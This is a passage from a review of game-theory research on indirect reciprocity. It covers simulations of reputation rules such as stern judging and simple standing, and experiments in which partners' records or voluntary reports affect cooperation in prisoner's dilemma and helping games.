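Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, reached a similar result without assuming that everyone shares one idea of good behaviour. Their players see what a partner did last and what that partner's own partner had done before. A strategy specifies whether to help in each of the four possible cases, so there are 16 strategies. Only four outcomes could be stable, and universal defection is one of them. Of the two stable outcomes with cooperation, one mixes unconditional cooperators with players who refuse only those who refused a helper. The other,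 which arises when helping requires a larger sacrifice, adds two more strategies. Unconditional cooperators therefore persist in both cooperative outcomes without undermining them. Players in this model make mistakes, as they do in the mixed populations that Nowak and Sigmund describe.

Excusing refusals also matters for collective action, in which a whole group benefits from each member's contribution. Punishing people who do not contribute usually lowers the punisher's own payoff, so everyone would rather leave it to others, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Panchanathan and Boyd's 2004 paper *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* offers a solution. As Nowak and Sigmund describe it, players first decide whether to contribute to a common pool and then play the helping game, in which discriminators refuse to help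 anyone who did not contribute. Refusing saves the discriminator c and, because it is justified, does not harm her reputation, so contributors lose nothing by punishing.

The word "stabilize" in the title is apt because losing help is a serious threat only if many players would otherwise give it. Where hardly anyone helps or refuses help on these grounds, a player who contributes to the pool gets little in return.

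### When people disagree about who is good

The leading eight rely on a shared opinion of each player. If everyone has the same wrong opinion of Ben, the damage is limited, because all discriminators treat him alike and approve of each other for doing so. A mistake can do more damage when opinions are private. Suppose Anna mistakenly thinks that Ben is bad, while Carla correctly thinks that he is good. Anna refuses to help Ben, and Carla, who sees the refusal as unjustified, now thinks that Anna is bad. When Carla later refuses to help Anna, those who still think well of Anna think that Carla is bad.

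Sasaki and colleagues simulated both situations with 400 players on a ring, each connected to between 2 and 400 others. They randomly assigned each player one of three strategies: always help, never help or discriminate. Each generation played 50 periods, after which players compared payoffs with a neighbour and tended to copy the strategy that had earned more. In the public version, one observer judged each decision and everyone adopted the verdict. In the private version, all players observed every decision but judged it independently. Each judgement had a 1% chance of being wrong.

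With public verdicts, simple standing and stern judging led to almost full cooperation when b was large compared with c. Cooperation reached at most about 60% under shunning and 80% under image scoring. Making verdicts private had little effect under simple standing or image scoring, but it lowered the maximum under shunning to about 20%. Under stern judging, cooperation fell to zero except where benefits were high and players had few neighbours.

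Disagreement harms stern judging so much because it makes every choice risky. If observers disagree about Ben, some will condemn Anna for helping him and others will condemn her for refusing. Under simple standing nobody condemns her for helping, so observers who disagree about Ben can still agree about Anna, and one act of help restores her good reputation with everyone who sees it. Gossip might restore agreement under stern judging, but Nowak and Sigmund point out that people can also use it to spread false rumours.

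Longer memory, like private errors, gives reason to doubt stern judging. In *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation*, Xia, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020) simulated discriminators who judge several of a partner's past decisions instead of only the last one, and stern judging again produced the least cooperation of the four rules. Evolutionary stability under public information is therefore a poor guide to how well a rule works when people remember more or see the same action differently.

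### Clusters and the choice of partners

A few discriminators fail mainly because meetings are random, so they rarely meet each other. Suppose they are still rare but meet another discriminator in a fraction r of their encounters. They then earn r(b − c) − (1 − r)c(1 − q) on average, while most defectors meet only other defectors and earn nothing. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, discriminators earn more than these defectors if r is greater than 20%, whereas under random meeting they would have to make up half the population to do better.

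On a network, though, discriminators compete mainly with the defectors next to them, who do have someone to exploit. Imagine a square grid on which everyone plays with four neighbours and copies neighbours who earn more. With the same payoffs, and refusals again harmless, the average earnings per encounter are:

| Discriminators surrounded by defectors | Each discriminator at the edge | A defector next to one of them |
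|---|---|---|
| Two side by side | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| A block of four | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| A large cluster with a straight edge | 1.375 | 0.375 |

The pair disappears, but the block of four can grow. If players had no information about their neighbours, members of the block would earn 0.5 and the defectors next to them 0.75, so the block would shrink. Reputation thus reduces the size of the cluster needed to start cooperation, but the cluster still has to form somehow. On a fixed grid, it is also hard to tell how much of the effect is due to reputation, because neighbours meet repeatedly and could rely on direct reciprocity.

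Gossip within a network makes defectors easier to identify. David-Barrett (2023), in *Clustering drives cooperation on reputation networks, all else fixed*, modelled ten players with four connections each. All players began by trusting everyone, and cooperators stopped cooperating with anyone who had cheated them or whom enough of their trusted friends considered a cheater. With gossip, cooperators needed fewer interactions before they earned more than cheaters, and they needed fewer still in networks where a player's friends were also friends with each other. But a lone cooperator never caught up with the cheaters, and David-Barrett states that the model is "not about the emergence of cooperation, only the maintenance".

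Choosing partners can bring cooperators together without a fixed network. *Reputation-Based Conditional Interaction Supports Cooperation in Well-Mixed Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Chen, Schick and colleagues, 2012) models players who interact only if their reputations are similar enough. Cooperating with many partners improves a player's reputation, so cooperators and defectors gradually separate. If players accepted partners however different their reputations, defectors won, as they do when players meet at random. If players tolerated almost no difference, cooperators could not interact even with each other, and defectors won again. Moderate tolerance led to full cooperation when the cost of cooperating was low enough relative to its benefit, though the cooperators still split into at least two groups that did not interact with each other.

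Reputation can also influence whom people imitate. In *Inferring Reputation Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Social Dilemma Games*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012) let players on a grid identify their most reputable neighbour with some probability and consider copying that neighbour's strategy. Cooperators with high reputations ended up at the centres of clusters of imitators. With a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, cooperators survived until the payoff for defecting against a cooperator reached 1.14, compared with 1.066 without the mechanism. The game was a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating with a defector earns no less than defecting against one. This removed one of the disadvantages that make it hard for isolated cooperators to survive.

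### Learning and the abrupt switch

Players might also get past the barrier by trial and error. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, simulated 10,000 players on a square grid using Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action in each situation. The six situations were the possible numbers of cooperators, from zero to five, among the player and its four neighbours. Players usually chose the action with the higher estimate, but 1% of the time they chose at random.

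Unusually, reputation in this model determines how much players care about others, not whom they help. Each player has a score between 0 and 1 that rises with cooperation and falls with defection. If the neighbours' average score is r, a player learns from a reward that gives weight 1 − r to the player's own payoff and weight r to the neighbours' average payoff. The model therefore tests a feedback between cooperation and concern for others rather than the effect of information about partners.

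The payoffs correspond to a donation game in which helping costs c and gives the partner 1 + c. At costs of up to 0.42, the population could reach full cooperation. At somewhat higher costs, it switched abruptly to full defection. Near the switch, at a cost of 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with almost none, although they differed only in their random starting conditions. Cooperation succeeded where clusters survived an early decline and then grew and merged, and failed where they shrank. It also required players to revise their estimates slowly and give a lot of weight to future rewards.

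A simplified calculation by Zhao and colleagues shows where the switch comes from. Cooperating reduces a player's own payoff by c and raises the neighbours' average payoff by (1 + c)/4. With the weights above, it is worthwhile if −(1 − r)c + r(1 + c)/4 is positive, or

r > 4c / (1 + 5c).

At a cost of 0.47, the neighbours' average reputation must exceed 0.56. Cooperation raises reputations and high reputations encourage cooperation, so neighbourhoods above this level tend to improve and those below it tend to get worse. The system is again bistable with a barrier, though the mechanism differs from Nowak and Sigmund's.

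### Where the simulations begin

Zhao and colleagues gave players random initial reputations that averaged 0.5. According to their formula, the reputation level needed for cooperation is below 0.5 whenever the cost is less than 1/3, so in that range the average neighbourhood favoured cooperation from the start. The success of these runs shows that cooperation can grow from a half-cooperative population, but not that it can arise among defectors. Other simulations began similarly.

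| Simulation | Players at the start |
|---|---|
| Nowak and Sigmund, first run | about half willing to help a player without a record |
| Wang and colleagues | half cooperators |
| Chen and colleagues | half cooperators |
| Sasaki and colleagues | equal chances of always helping, never helping and discriminating; all reputations good |
| Xia and colleagues | one-third each of the same three strategies |
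| Zhao and colleagues | half cooperating; average reputation 0.5 |

Random starts can place the population above the barrier, even though they appear neutral. In Xia and colleagues' approximation for image scoring, if discriminators never help defectors, average cooperation settles at about the share of unconditional cooperators divided by the share of players who are not discriminators. If the population starts with equal shares of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors, that is (1/3)/(2/3), or 50%. Discriminators who require a partner to have helped in just under half of past decisions will then help each other. With 10% discriminators, 10% unconditional cooperators and 80% defectors, average cooperation would be only 11%, and the same discriminators would refuse even one another because their records would be so poor.

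Some results show cooperation growing from low levels. In Zhao and colleagues' runs near the switch, cooperation sometimes fell almost to zero before recovering, although it regrew from clusters that had survived. They also tried starting with little cooperation and low reputations, and describe cooperative areas expanding, but at a cost of only 0.1, where a neighbourhood needs an average reputation of just 0.27 for cooperation to be worthwhile.

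Better evidence comes from Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations with mutation, in which one offspring in a thousand adopted a random strategy. Populations of 100 went through endless cycles in which unconditional cooperators replaced discriminators, defectors replaced the cooperators, and eventually discriminators returned, so cooperation restarted after defectors had taken over. Nowak and Sigmund attribute this to the small population, in which the share of discriminators can rise above the required level by chance.

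The conditions were favourable to cooperation, since the benefit of help was ten times its cost. With about six interactions per lifetime, the barrier is roughly 14 players in 100, according to the formula for their simpler model. If the benefit were only three times the cost, the barrier would be about 47 in 100, which would seldom be overcome by chance.

Cooperation was also less common in larger populations. In a further set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players observed each decision. Averaged over ten million generations, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. Half the players saw any given decision in the smallest population, but only a tenth did in the largest, where chance fluctuations were also smaller. Discriminators in the largest population therefore needed more luck to become common and had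 less information to help them stay common.

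## Experiments with one fixed partner

Experimenters test reputation between two players by having pairs play a known number of rounds together and comparing them with people who change partners after every round. If fixed pairs cooperate more, the prospect of meeting again increases cooperation. It is harder to show that players build a reputation in the sense of Kreps and colleagues, by imitating a tit-for-tat player until near the end.

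### Fixed partners against strangers

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), tested this model directly. Players in four groups made 200 choices each. The "Partners" played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. The "Strangers" played 200 single-round games. The other two groups played like the Partners, except that a player might face a computer programmed to play tit-for-tat. The chance of this was 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

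The Strangers cooperated least, and the group with a 50% chance of facing the computer cooperated most. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, report that all three groups with fixed partners behaved broadly alike by the end of the session. More than 60% of players cooperated in the first round, more than half cooperated for at least six rounds, and fewer than 10% cooperated in the last. The Strangers cooperated less than 30% of the time in the final ten rounds, but Andreoni and Miller stress that cooperation persisted through all 200 games. They conclude that the reputation model predicts behaviour well and that a significant number of people really are altruists.

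The effect of the computer fits the model, because people who think their partner is more likely to play tit-for-tat should cooperate for longer. But in about half of their games, these players also met a partner who reliably returned cooperation, so people who simply repay kindness would have cooperated more too.

Cooper and colleagues ran a similar comparison at the University of Iowa, with payoffs of T = 1000, R = 800, P = 350 and S = 0. Forty students played 20 single-round games, each against a new partner. The order of the games kept a player's choices from influencing anyone they would meet later, which ruled out the contagion that sustains cooperation in Kandori's communities. Another 30 students played ten single-round games for practice and then two ten-round games, each with one fixed partner.

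The students who kept changing partners cooperated 38% of the time in their first ten games and 22% in their last ten. Those with fixed partners cooperated 52% of the time in their first ten-round game and 57% in their second. Embrey and colleagues calculated the figures in the table from the raw data of both experiments.

| Fixed partners, ten rounds | Andreoni and Miller, game 1 | Game 20 | Cooper and colleagues, game 1 | Game 2 |
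|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 36% | 86% | 60% | 67% |
| Cooperation in round 10 | 14% | 0% | 20% | 27% |
| Average over all rounds | 17% | 47% | 52% | 57% |
| Average round of first defection | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

In the first round of the Iowa experiment, the cooperation rate of students with a fixed partner was 38 to 45 percentage points above the 22% rate of students who changed partners. Over all ten rounds the gap was 30 to 35 points, so the whole advantage of a fixed partner was present before anyone had a record. Cooperation between fixed partners then stayed above 50% until round 9 and collapsed in round 10. If reputation only stabilised cooperation, one would expect both groups to start at similar levels and cooperation to decline less between fixed partners.

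Players may need time to learn to cooperate from the first round, however. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, only 5 of the 14 Partners cooperated in the first round of their first game, compared with 12 in the first round of their last. The students in Iowa had already practised, though only with changing partners, and the payoffs in their game were more favourable to cooperators.

### Selfish imitation or goodwill

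Averages of this kind largely fit the model of Kreps and colleagues, but Cooper and colleagues found that individual behaviour did not. In the model, nobody cooperates after either player has defected, and selfish players never cooperate in the last round. Only 3 of 30 pairs met both conditions. Counting each student once per game, 15 of 60 players did nothing inconsistent with the model.

This is a strict test, since one stray choice is enough to fail it, but the timing of cooperation also differed from the prediction. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues calculated, selfish players randomise, and cooperation falls from almost 70% in round 1 to below 10% by round 5. The students were still cooperating more than half the time in round 9. In the last round, they cooperated in 14 of 60 cases, which cannot be explained by selfish players imitating cooperative ones.

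Altruism alone does not explain the cooperation in the ten-round games either. Of the 40 students who changed partners, 5 cooperated more than half the time in their last ten games, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that 12.5% were altruists. If only altruists cooperated in the ten-round games, cooperation would continue past round 1 only when both partners were altruists. To keep cooperation above 50%, more than 70% of players would have to be altruists, because the chance that both partners are altruists would then be 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5.

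With so many altruists around, selfish players would do better by imitating them. According to Cooper and colleagues' formula, constant defection stops being the best choice for selfish players once the share of altruists exceeds

(P − S) / [(P − S) + 9(R − P)] = 350 / (350 + 9 × 450) ≈ 8%.

The estimated 12.5% is above this. A few altruists therefore give everyone else a reason to cooperate, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. Cooper and colleagues conclude that neither is sufficient alone. A model that combines them fits about 30% of pairs perfectly but mispredicts how cooperation changes over the ten rounds.

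A player who defects in the last round may be selfish or may expect the partner to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, designed an experiment to separate these motives. Fixed pairs played a game that had a 60% chance of continuing after each round, with one player moving first and the other responding. Before learning whether a round was the last, first movers chose what to do if it was and what to do if it was not. Second movers did the same for each possible move by their partner. A second mover who returns cooperation only if the game continues must be doing so for future gain, since that choice already assumes the partner has cooperated.

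| Second mover's plan | Share of plans | Share of second movers' cooperative actions |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% | none |
| Return cooperation only if the game continues | 33% | 57% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% | 14% |
| Always cooperate | 5% | 17% |

Reuben and Suetens call the plan in the second row "reputation building" and so attribute 57% of second movers' cooperation to it. The plan seems to have influenced partners: when the game continued, first movers cooperated 79% of the time if the second mover had just cooperated and 28% if not. But the plan's expected earnings were 48.0 points, no better than the 48.1 points from constant defection.

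The answers also explain most of the final collapse. Actual cooperation was 32.9 percentage points lower in last rounds than in earlier ones. Of this drop, 18.6 points came from first movers who expected defection, 13.6 from second movers who stopped cooperating once no rounds remained, and only 0.8 from second movers reacting to defection. The distinction was already clear in the first round, before players had any experience of each other, which is further evidence that the prospect of future rounds raises the starting level of cooperation.

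Reuben and Suetens chose payoffs for which selfish players cannot sustain cooperation if they know each other to be selfish. With T = 33, R = 22 and P = 15, trigger strategies require a continuation probability of at least (33 − 22)/(33 − 15), or 61%. The actual probability was 60%, so a small misjudgement or a little goodwill would have made these strategies worthwhile. The 57% therefore includes all cooperation for future gain, and only some of it need involve pretending to be a different kind of person. The games were also short, averaging 2.7 rounds, and each pair played only one.

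### Showing a partner's record from earlier games

In these experiments, nobody outside the pair learned how the partners played, so the higher starting level of cooperation is an effect of expected direct reciprocity. We cannot tell from it whether cooperation would rise further, or last longer, if third parties also had this information.

Cox and colleagues did pass on a record, to test whether doing so destroys cooperation by exposing selfish players. They had 264 students at Ohio State University play five ten-round games, each against a different partner, and then five more against new partners. Players kept the role of first or second mover throughout. In half of the sessions, both players could look up how the other had played in the first five games, while in the other half only second movers could. During those first five games, nobody knew that later partners might see how they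 had played.

| Share of cooperative choices | First five games | Last five games |
|---|---|---|
| First movers who never see their partner's record | 43.2% | 53.4% |
| First movers who see it in the last five games | 42.9% | 60.9% |
| Second movers whose record stays hidden | 56.4% | 67.5% |
| Second movers whose record is shown in the last five games | 57.0% | 73.1% |

The figures for second movers are the shares of rounds in which they were willing to return cooperation. Cooperation rose in all sessions, but more where first movers could see their partner's record. The differences in the last five games are uncertain (p = 0.063 for first movers and 0.071 for second movers in one-sided tests, and 0.126 and 0.141 in two-sided tests). The evidence on opening moves is clearer. In the last five games, 87% of first movers who could see the record usually opened with cooperation, compared with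 65% of those who could not (p = 0.007).

Cooperation did not fall, which matters more for the reputation model. In the sessions with full disclosure, the records of 38 second movers showed that they had mostly defected at once or cooperated first and defected later. Once exposed, they should have had no reason to cooperate, but only 10 of them mostly defected at the first opportunity in the later games. First movers who had rarely trusted anyone cooperated for longer when they could see a record, even a bad one, but those who had been trusting became more cautious with partners who had bad records.

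Cox and colleagues explain this by assuming that players guess how long a partner will keep playing tit-for-tat and plan to defect just before the partner stops, without considering what the partner expects of them. A record showing that Ben usually defects in round 8 reveals that he is selfish, but it still reassures Anna if she had feared that he would defect in round 1.

Cox and colleagues therefore reject reputation building as the explanation for cooperation, whereas Reuben and Suetens find that it explains most of it. The results are compatible because the two papers define reputation building differently. Reuben and Suetens include any selfish player who cooperates to keep a profitable partnership going, while Cox and colleagues also require that the player rely on the partner's uncertainty about whether the player is selfish. Their experiment shows that cooperation survives without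 that uncertainty. Since the disclosure came as a surprise, the experiment shows how people respond to a record, but not whether they behave better when they know that they are creating one.

### How experience changes the final collapse

If players learned to reason backwards from the last round, they should defect earlier in each new game. Early experiments gave conflicting results. Among Andreoni and Miller's Partners, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over 20 games. Selten and Stoecker (1986), whose experiment Embrey and colleagues review, had students play 25 ten-round games and found that the round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25.

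Embrey and colleagues found that players were learning in two ways at once. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most adopt a so-called threshold strategy, in which they cooperate up to a certain round as long as the partner does, and defect from then on. Among Andreoni and Miller's Partners, the share of play that fits this description rose from 29% in the first game to 79% in the last. Once players use such strategies, each does best by defecting one round before the partner, so defection gradually starts earlier.

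Suppose that half of all pairs first defect in round 1 and the other half in round 8, so the average first defection is in round 4.5. If all pairs later come to first defect in round 7, the average rises to 7. Defection then appears to start later, although among pairs that cooperate at first, it starts one round earlier.

In their own experiment, Embrey and colleagues had students play 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39, while T and S varied. A player can expect to earn as much from a trigger strategy as from constant defection only if they think the partner is likely enough to use a trigger strategy too. This minimum probability can be calculated for each version of the game.

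| Rounds | T and S | Belief needed | Round-1 cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-1 cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87 and 5 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| 4 | 63 and 22 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| 8 | 87 and 5 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| 8 | 63 and 22 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

Experience raised the starting level of cooperation in both eight-round versions. The declines in the four-round versions were not statistically significant. The two versions that require the same belief had similar starting levels, although one was twice as long as the other. This suggests that people cooperate more in longer games because cooperation is worth more, not because it is harder to reason back from a distant last round.

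Last-round cooperation fell to between 3 and 4% in all four versions. In the version most favourable to cooperation, pairs that cooperated in round 1 stopped cooperating about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student's choices and used it to simulate up to 1,000 games. In the simulations of the most favourable version, cooperation kept declining, but so slowly that first-round cooperation could remain above 80% even after many games. In the other three, it soon fell below 10%.

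Cooperation declined but did not collapse in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier in later games, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players sustained it by never defecting first, even though this cost them a significant part of their earnings.

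## Experiments with strangers who see each other's record

If players change partners after every round, direct reciprocity has little effect. Experimenters can then show some players their partner's past actions, show others nothing, and attribute the difference in cooperation to the record. This works less well in small groups. In a group of four, a player meets each of the others every third round on average, so some experimenters use larger groups and make sure no two players meet twice.

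### One past action and its context

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, used this strict design. They had 192 students at Penn State University play the helping game for cash in groups of 16. Each group played 14 rounds, and the players knew this number in advance. A donor could give the recipient $1.25 by giving up 25 cents in half of the groups, or 75 cents in the other half. Everyone was a donor seven times and mostly alternated between the two roles.

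Some donors knew nothing about the recipient. Others saw whether the recipient had helped or refused in his last turn as donor, which researchers call first-order information. The rest also saw the context of that decision, called second-order information. If Ben had refused to help Carla, for example, a donor paired with Ben also learned whether Carla had helped or refused in her own last turn as donor.

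Donors who saw no record helped 75% of the time at the low cost and 19% at the high cost. The rates in the other groups can be estimated from how donors responded to records. At the high cost, donors who saw only the last action helped 43% of recipients who had helped and 30% of those who had refused. If a share x of donors help, about the same share of recipients have a record of helping, so x = 0.43x + 0.30(1 − x), which makes x about 35%. The same calculation gives the other estimates in the table.

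| What the donor sees | Helping costs 25 cents | Helping costs 75 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 19% |
| Recipient's last action | about 65% | about 35% |
| Last action and its context | about 85% | about 44% |

At the high cost, each additional piece of information raised helping. At the low cost, seeing the last action raised helping only when donors also saw its context. With just two groups per condition, chance could explain some of this. The six high-cost groups ranked exactly as expected, which has a 1 in 90 probability by chance. At the low cost, the two groups that saw the context again came first, but those that saw only the last action were mixed with those that saw nothing. A ranking at least this close to the prediction has a 10% probability by chance.

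In 10 of the 12 groups, helping was lowest in the last round. In that round, helping did not differ significantly between groups with the same cost of helping, whatever information they had.

Donors responded to records, but often too weakly to make helping profitable. Because players mostly alternated between roles, each decision affected about one later chance of receiving help. Helping therefore recovered its cost only if it raised the chance of getting $1.25 by at least the ratio of cost to benefit, which was 20 percentage points at the low cost and 60 at the high cost.

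| Information and cost | Recipient last refused | Recipient last helped | Difference (points) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last action, 25 cents | 58% | 69% | 11 | 20 |
| Last action, 75 cents | 30% | 43% | 13 | 60 |
| With context, 25 cents | 57% | 90% | 33 | 20 |
| With context, 75 cents | 31% | 60% | 29 | 60 |

By this reckoning, donors earned back what they gave only when the cost was low and the recipient's record included the context. At the high cost, donors gave up 75 cents and could expect at most 36 cents back, so selfish reputation building cannot explain all of the helping. When the cost was high and there were no records, donors who had been helped in their last turn as recipient were also more likely to help (39% of the time, compared with 12% for those who had not been helped). This resembles the contagion in Kandori's communities, although Bolton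 and colleagues note that a sense of fairness could have the same effect.

Whether a recipient had previously faced a helper or a refuser mattered less than one might expect from models in which players excuse justified refusals. At the high cost, donors helped 32% of recipients who had refused to help a refuser and 29% of those who had refused to help a helper. The gap was larger among recipients who had helped, with 66% receiving help if they had helped a helper and 49% if they had helped a refuser. Neither difference is significant at the 5% level. Most donors seem to have given more weight to what the recipient had done than to whom the recipient had faced.

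### Longer records

*Social status and group norms* (Seinen and Schram, 2006) found a much larger effect. Donors could pay 150 points to give the recipient 250, the same ratio of cost to benefit as in Bolton and colleagues' high-cost groups. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021), which reanalysed the data, lists 112 participants in groups of 14, more than 90 rounds, and records of up to six past decisions. Donors helped 70% of the time when they could see such records and 22% when they could not, according to *Reputational cues in repeated trust games* (Boero, Bravo and colleagues, 2009).

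The 22% is close to the 19% that Bolton and colleagues found without records, while the 70% is about twice what they found when donors saw a single past action. The longer record may not explain all of that difference, because Seinen and Schram's players also met the same people repeatedly. Over 90 rounds, two members of a group of 14 meet about seven times. The experimenters led players to believe that the group was twice as large, so they would have expected about three meetings. Bolton and colleagues therefore object that the incentives of an ordinary repeated game could explain some of the cooperation.

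Donors in this experiment largely followed norms about how often a recipient should have helped in the past. Seinen and Schram report that these norms became similar within each group but differed between groups. This fits the theoretical result that the same information can support several equilibria, and it means a record alone does not determine how much cooperation follows.

Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, tested whether context adds anything to a longer record. They had 160 people in Amsterdam and Groningen play the helping game in groups of ten for 100 rounds, with random partners and roles. Helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250, which made it less attractive than in either of the earlier experiments. All donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In some groups they could also look up the context of one of these decisions,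 for free or for 5 points.

| Access to context | Groups | Average helping | Course over the 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 48% | declined |
| For 5 points | 6 | 51% | declined |
| Free | 6 | 60% | steady until the final rounds |

The averages do not differ significantly, but the trends suggest that free access to context prevented a decline in helping. This supports the view that additional information stabilises cooperation. The experiment cannot show the effect of having a record rather than none, because every donor had one.

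Donors who could look up the context did so in about a third of their decisions, mostly when the recipient had a mixed record. Most of their requests were about refusals rather than help (62.5% when access was free and 87.5% when they had to pay for it). Donors tended to help recipients who had refused to help an unhelpful person, but tended not to help those who had refused a helpful one.

Swakman and colleagues also analysed each participant separately and could classify 131 of them. The most common type looked only at actions, helping 4% of recipients who had refused three times and 81% of those who had helped three times. Many others used the context, and all but one of them responded to the reasons for refusals. Their behaviour is closer to simple standing than to stern judging, which also condemns help for bad recipients. A few people helped mainly to repair their own record, helping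 60% of the time after refusing twice but only 15% after helping twice.

Earlier evidence on context was mixed. Swakman and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Milinski and others in which context had no effect on indirect reciprocity. They suggest that players may struggle to make sense of a lot of information, which is why they limited each donor to one request.

Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, found no significant effect of records. In their experiment, 192 students at Osaka University played the prisoner's dilemma online in groups of four, with T = 35, R = 30, P = 15 and S = 5. Players met a random member of their group in each round, and the chance of another round was 14/15. Games lasted about 15 rounds on average, and students played several, each in a new group. These payoffs favoured reputation in theory, because Heller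 and Mohlin show that seeing two or more of a partner's actions can sustain cooperation when T − R is smaller than P − S.

| What players see of a partner's last five rounds | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.6% | 52.1% |
| Partner's actions | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Actions of the partner and of those the partner met | 63.6% | 58.5% |

Players who saw both sides of their partner's past games cooperated least at the start but most on average. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but if real, they would be a stabilising effect. In all three conditions, cooperation fell within games and gradually rose from one game to the next.

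Without records, an estimated 61% of students played tit-for-tat, even though the move they copied was usually not their next partner's. With records, 36% of students relied on them when the records showed only the partner's actions, and 58% did when the records showed both players' actions. But in every condition, more than 15% of students always defected, which Kamei and colleagues consider the main reason records did not help.

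The small groups may be another reason. Suppose Ben defects against Carla and defection then spreads as in Kandori's communities. If the two meet again in the next round, Carla punishes him. If they don't, they defect against the other two members, and from the third round on everyone defects. In a group this small, players learn of a defection almost as fast from experience as from records. As in the experiment by Corten and colleagues, the game was also long enough for selfish players to sustain cooperation with or without records, so theory did not predict which condition would do better.

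### A label instead of a record

Kamei and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments succeeded for reasons other than the information about past play. One of their examples is Stahl's *An experimental test of the efficacy of a simple reputation mechanism* (2013), in which players saw a colour instead of a list of past actions. Under a rule resembling simple standing, a green player who defected against another green player turned purple, but one who defected against a purple player stayed green.

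Tsvetkova lists 92 participants in groups of 22 or 24, who played games of 24 or 39 rounds with T = 90, R = 80, P = 20 and S = 10. This is equivalent to a donation game in which a player who cooperates loses 10 points and the partner gains 70. If partners were even 15 percentage points more likely to cooperate with green players than with purple ones, a player would almost immediately recover the points given up to earn a good colour.

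In Stahl's experiment, cooperation rose steadily as players gained experience if they could see colours showing each other's reputations, and fell steadily if they could not. This is the clearest evidence from experiments with changing partners that reputation can make cooperation grow over time, not just prevent its decline.

But the colours also showed players whether a past defection had been justified, which Bolton and colleagues' donors had to judge for themselves and mostly did half-heartedly. A rule that turns some players purple may also suggest to everyone whom they are supposed to punish, and so help them agree on an equilibrium. Cooperation therefore might not have risen if players had seen only a plain list of the same actions.

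### When players must supply the information

In these experiments, the experimenter kept the records. Outside such experiments, people have to report on one another, which takes effort and mainly benefits strangers. In *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Kamei and Nesterov (2024) studied whether players would report on their partners. They had 360 students at the University of York play up to six games in groups of eight, with a random partner in each round and a 95% chance of another round. The payoffs were T = 30, R = 25, P = 10 and S = 5.

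After each round, players could report what their partner had done, and the reports were always true. In some sessions, only the partner's next partner saw the report. In others, it became part of a public record that all later partners could read. Reporting was either free or cost one point, worth about two-thirds of a penny. In the control condition, nobody could report.

| Reporting | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds | Actions reported |
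|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 35.2% | none |
| Free, seen by next partner | 67.7% | 49.7% | 72% |
| One point, seen by next partner | somewhat higher than with no reporting | about the same as with no reporting | 21% |
| Free, public | 71.8% | 58.2% | 78% |
| One point, public | 65.6% | higher than with no reporting | 28% |

Free reporting raised cooperation in round 1 by 21 percentage points when only the next partner saw the report and by 25 points when everyone did. Averaged over all rounds, the gains were 14.5 and 23 points. The whole advantage was therefore present before anyone had a record in the current game, and cooperation then fell at least as much as it did without reporting. If reputation only slowed the decline, the advantage would have grown over the rounds instead. The round 1 figures combine several games, so they partly reflect experience from earlier games, but cooperation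 with free reporting was high from the first game on.

The evidence for the higher starting level is also stronger. Each condition had only three or four sessions. After allowing for the influence of people in the same session on each other, Kamei and Nesterov find a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between free public reporting and no reporting in round 1, and 0.050 for the difference over all rounds.

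When reporting was free, a full public record raised cooperation by 4 points in round 1 and 8.5 points over all rounds compared with a report on the last action, an effect that Kamei and Nesterov describe as small. The report on the last action thus achieved most of what the full record did, as Cuesta and colleagues' claim implies. But it did so by raising the initial level of cooperation, which their claim gives no reason to expect.

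A tiny fee made private reporting useless because players reported only a fifth of their partners' actions and usually knew nothing about the person they met next. A public record remained useful despite the fee because reports accumulated. With 28% of actions reported, a player's record would contain between five and six reports after 20 rounds. For the same one-point fee, a public report also reached an expected 20 later partners instead of one.

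Students who had to pay for public reports took several games to learn to use them. Cooperation rose from game to game and eventually came close to the level reached with free reporting. If cooperation collapsed before the records became useful, the students could start afresh in the next game, in a new group with no records.

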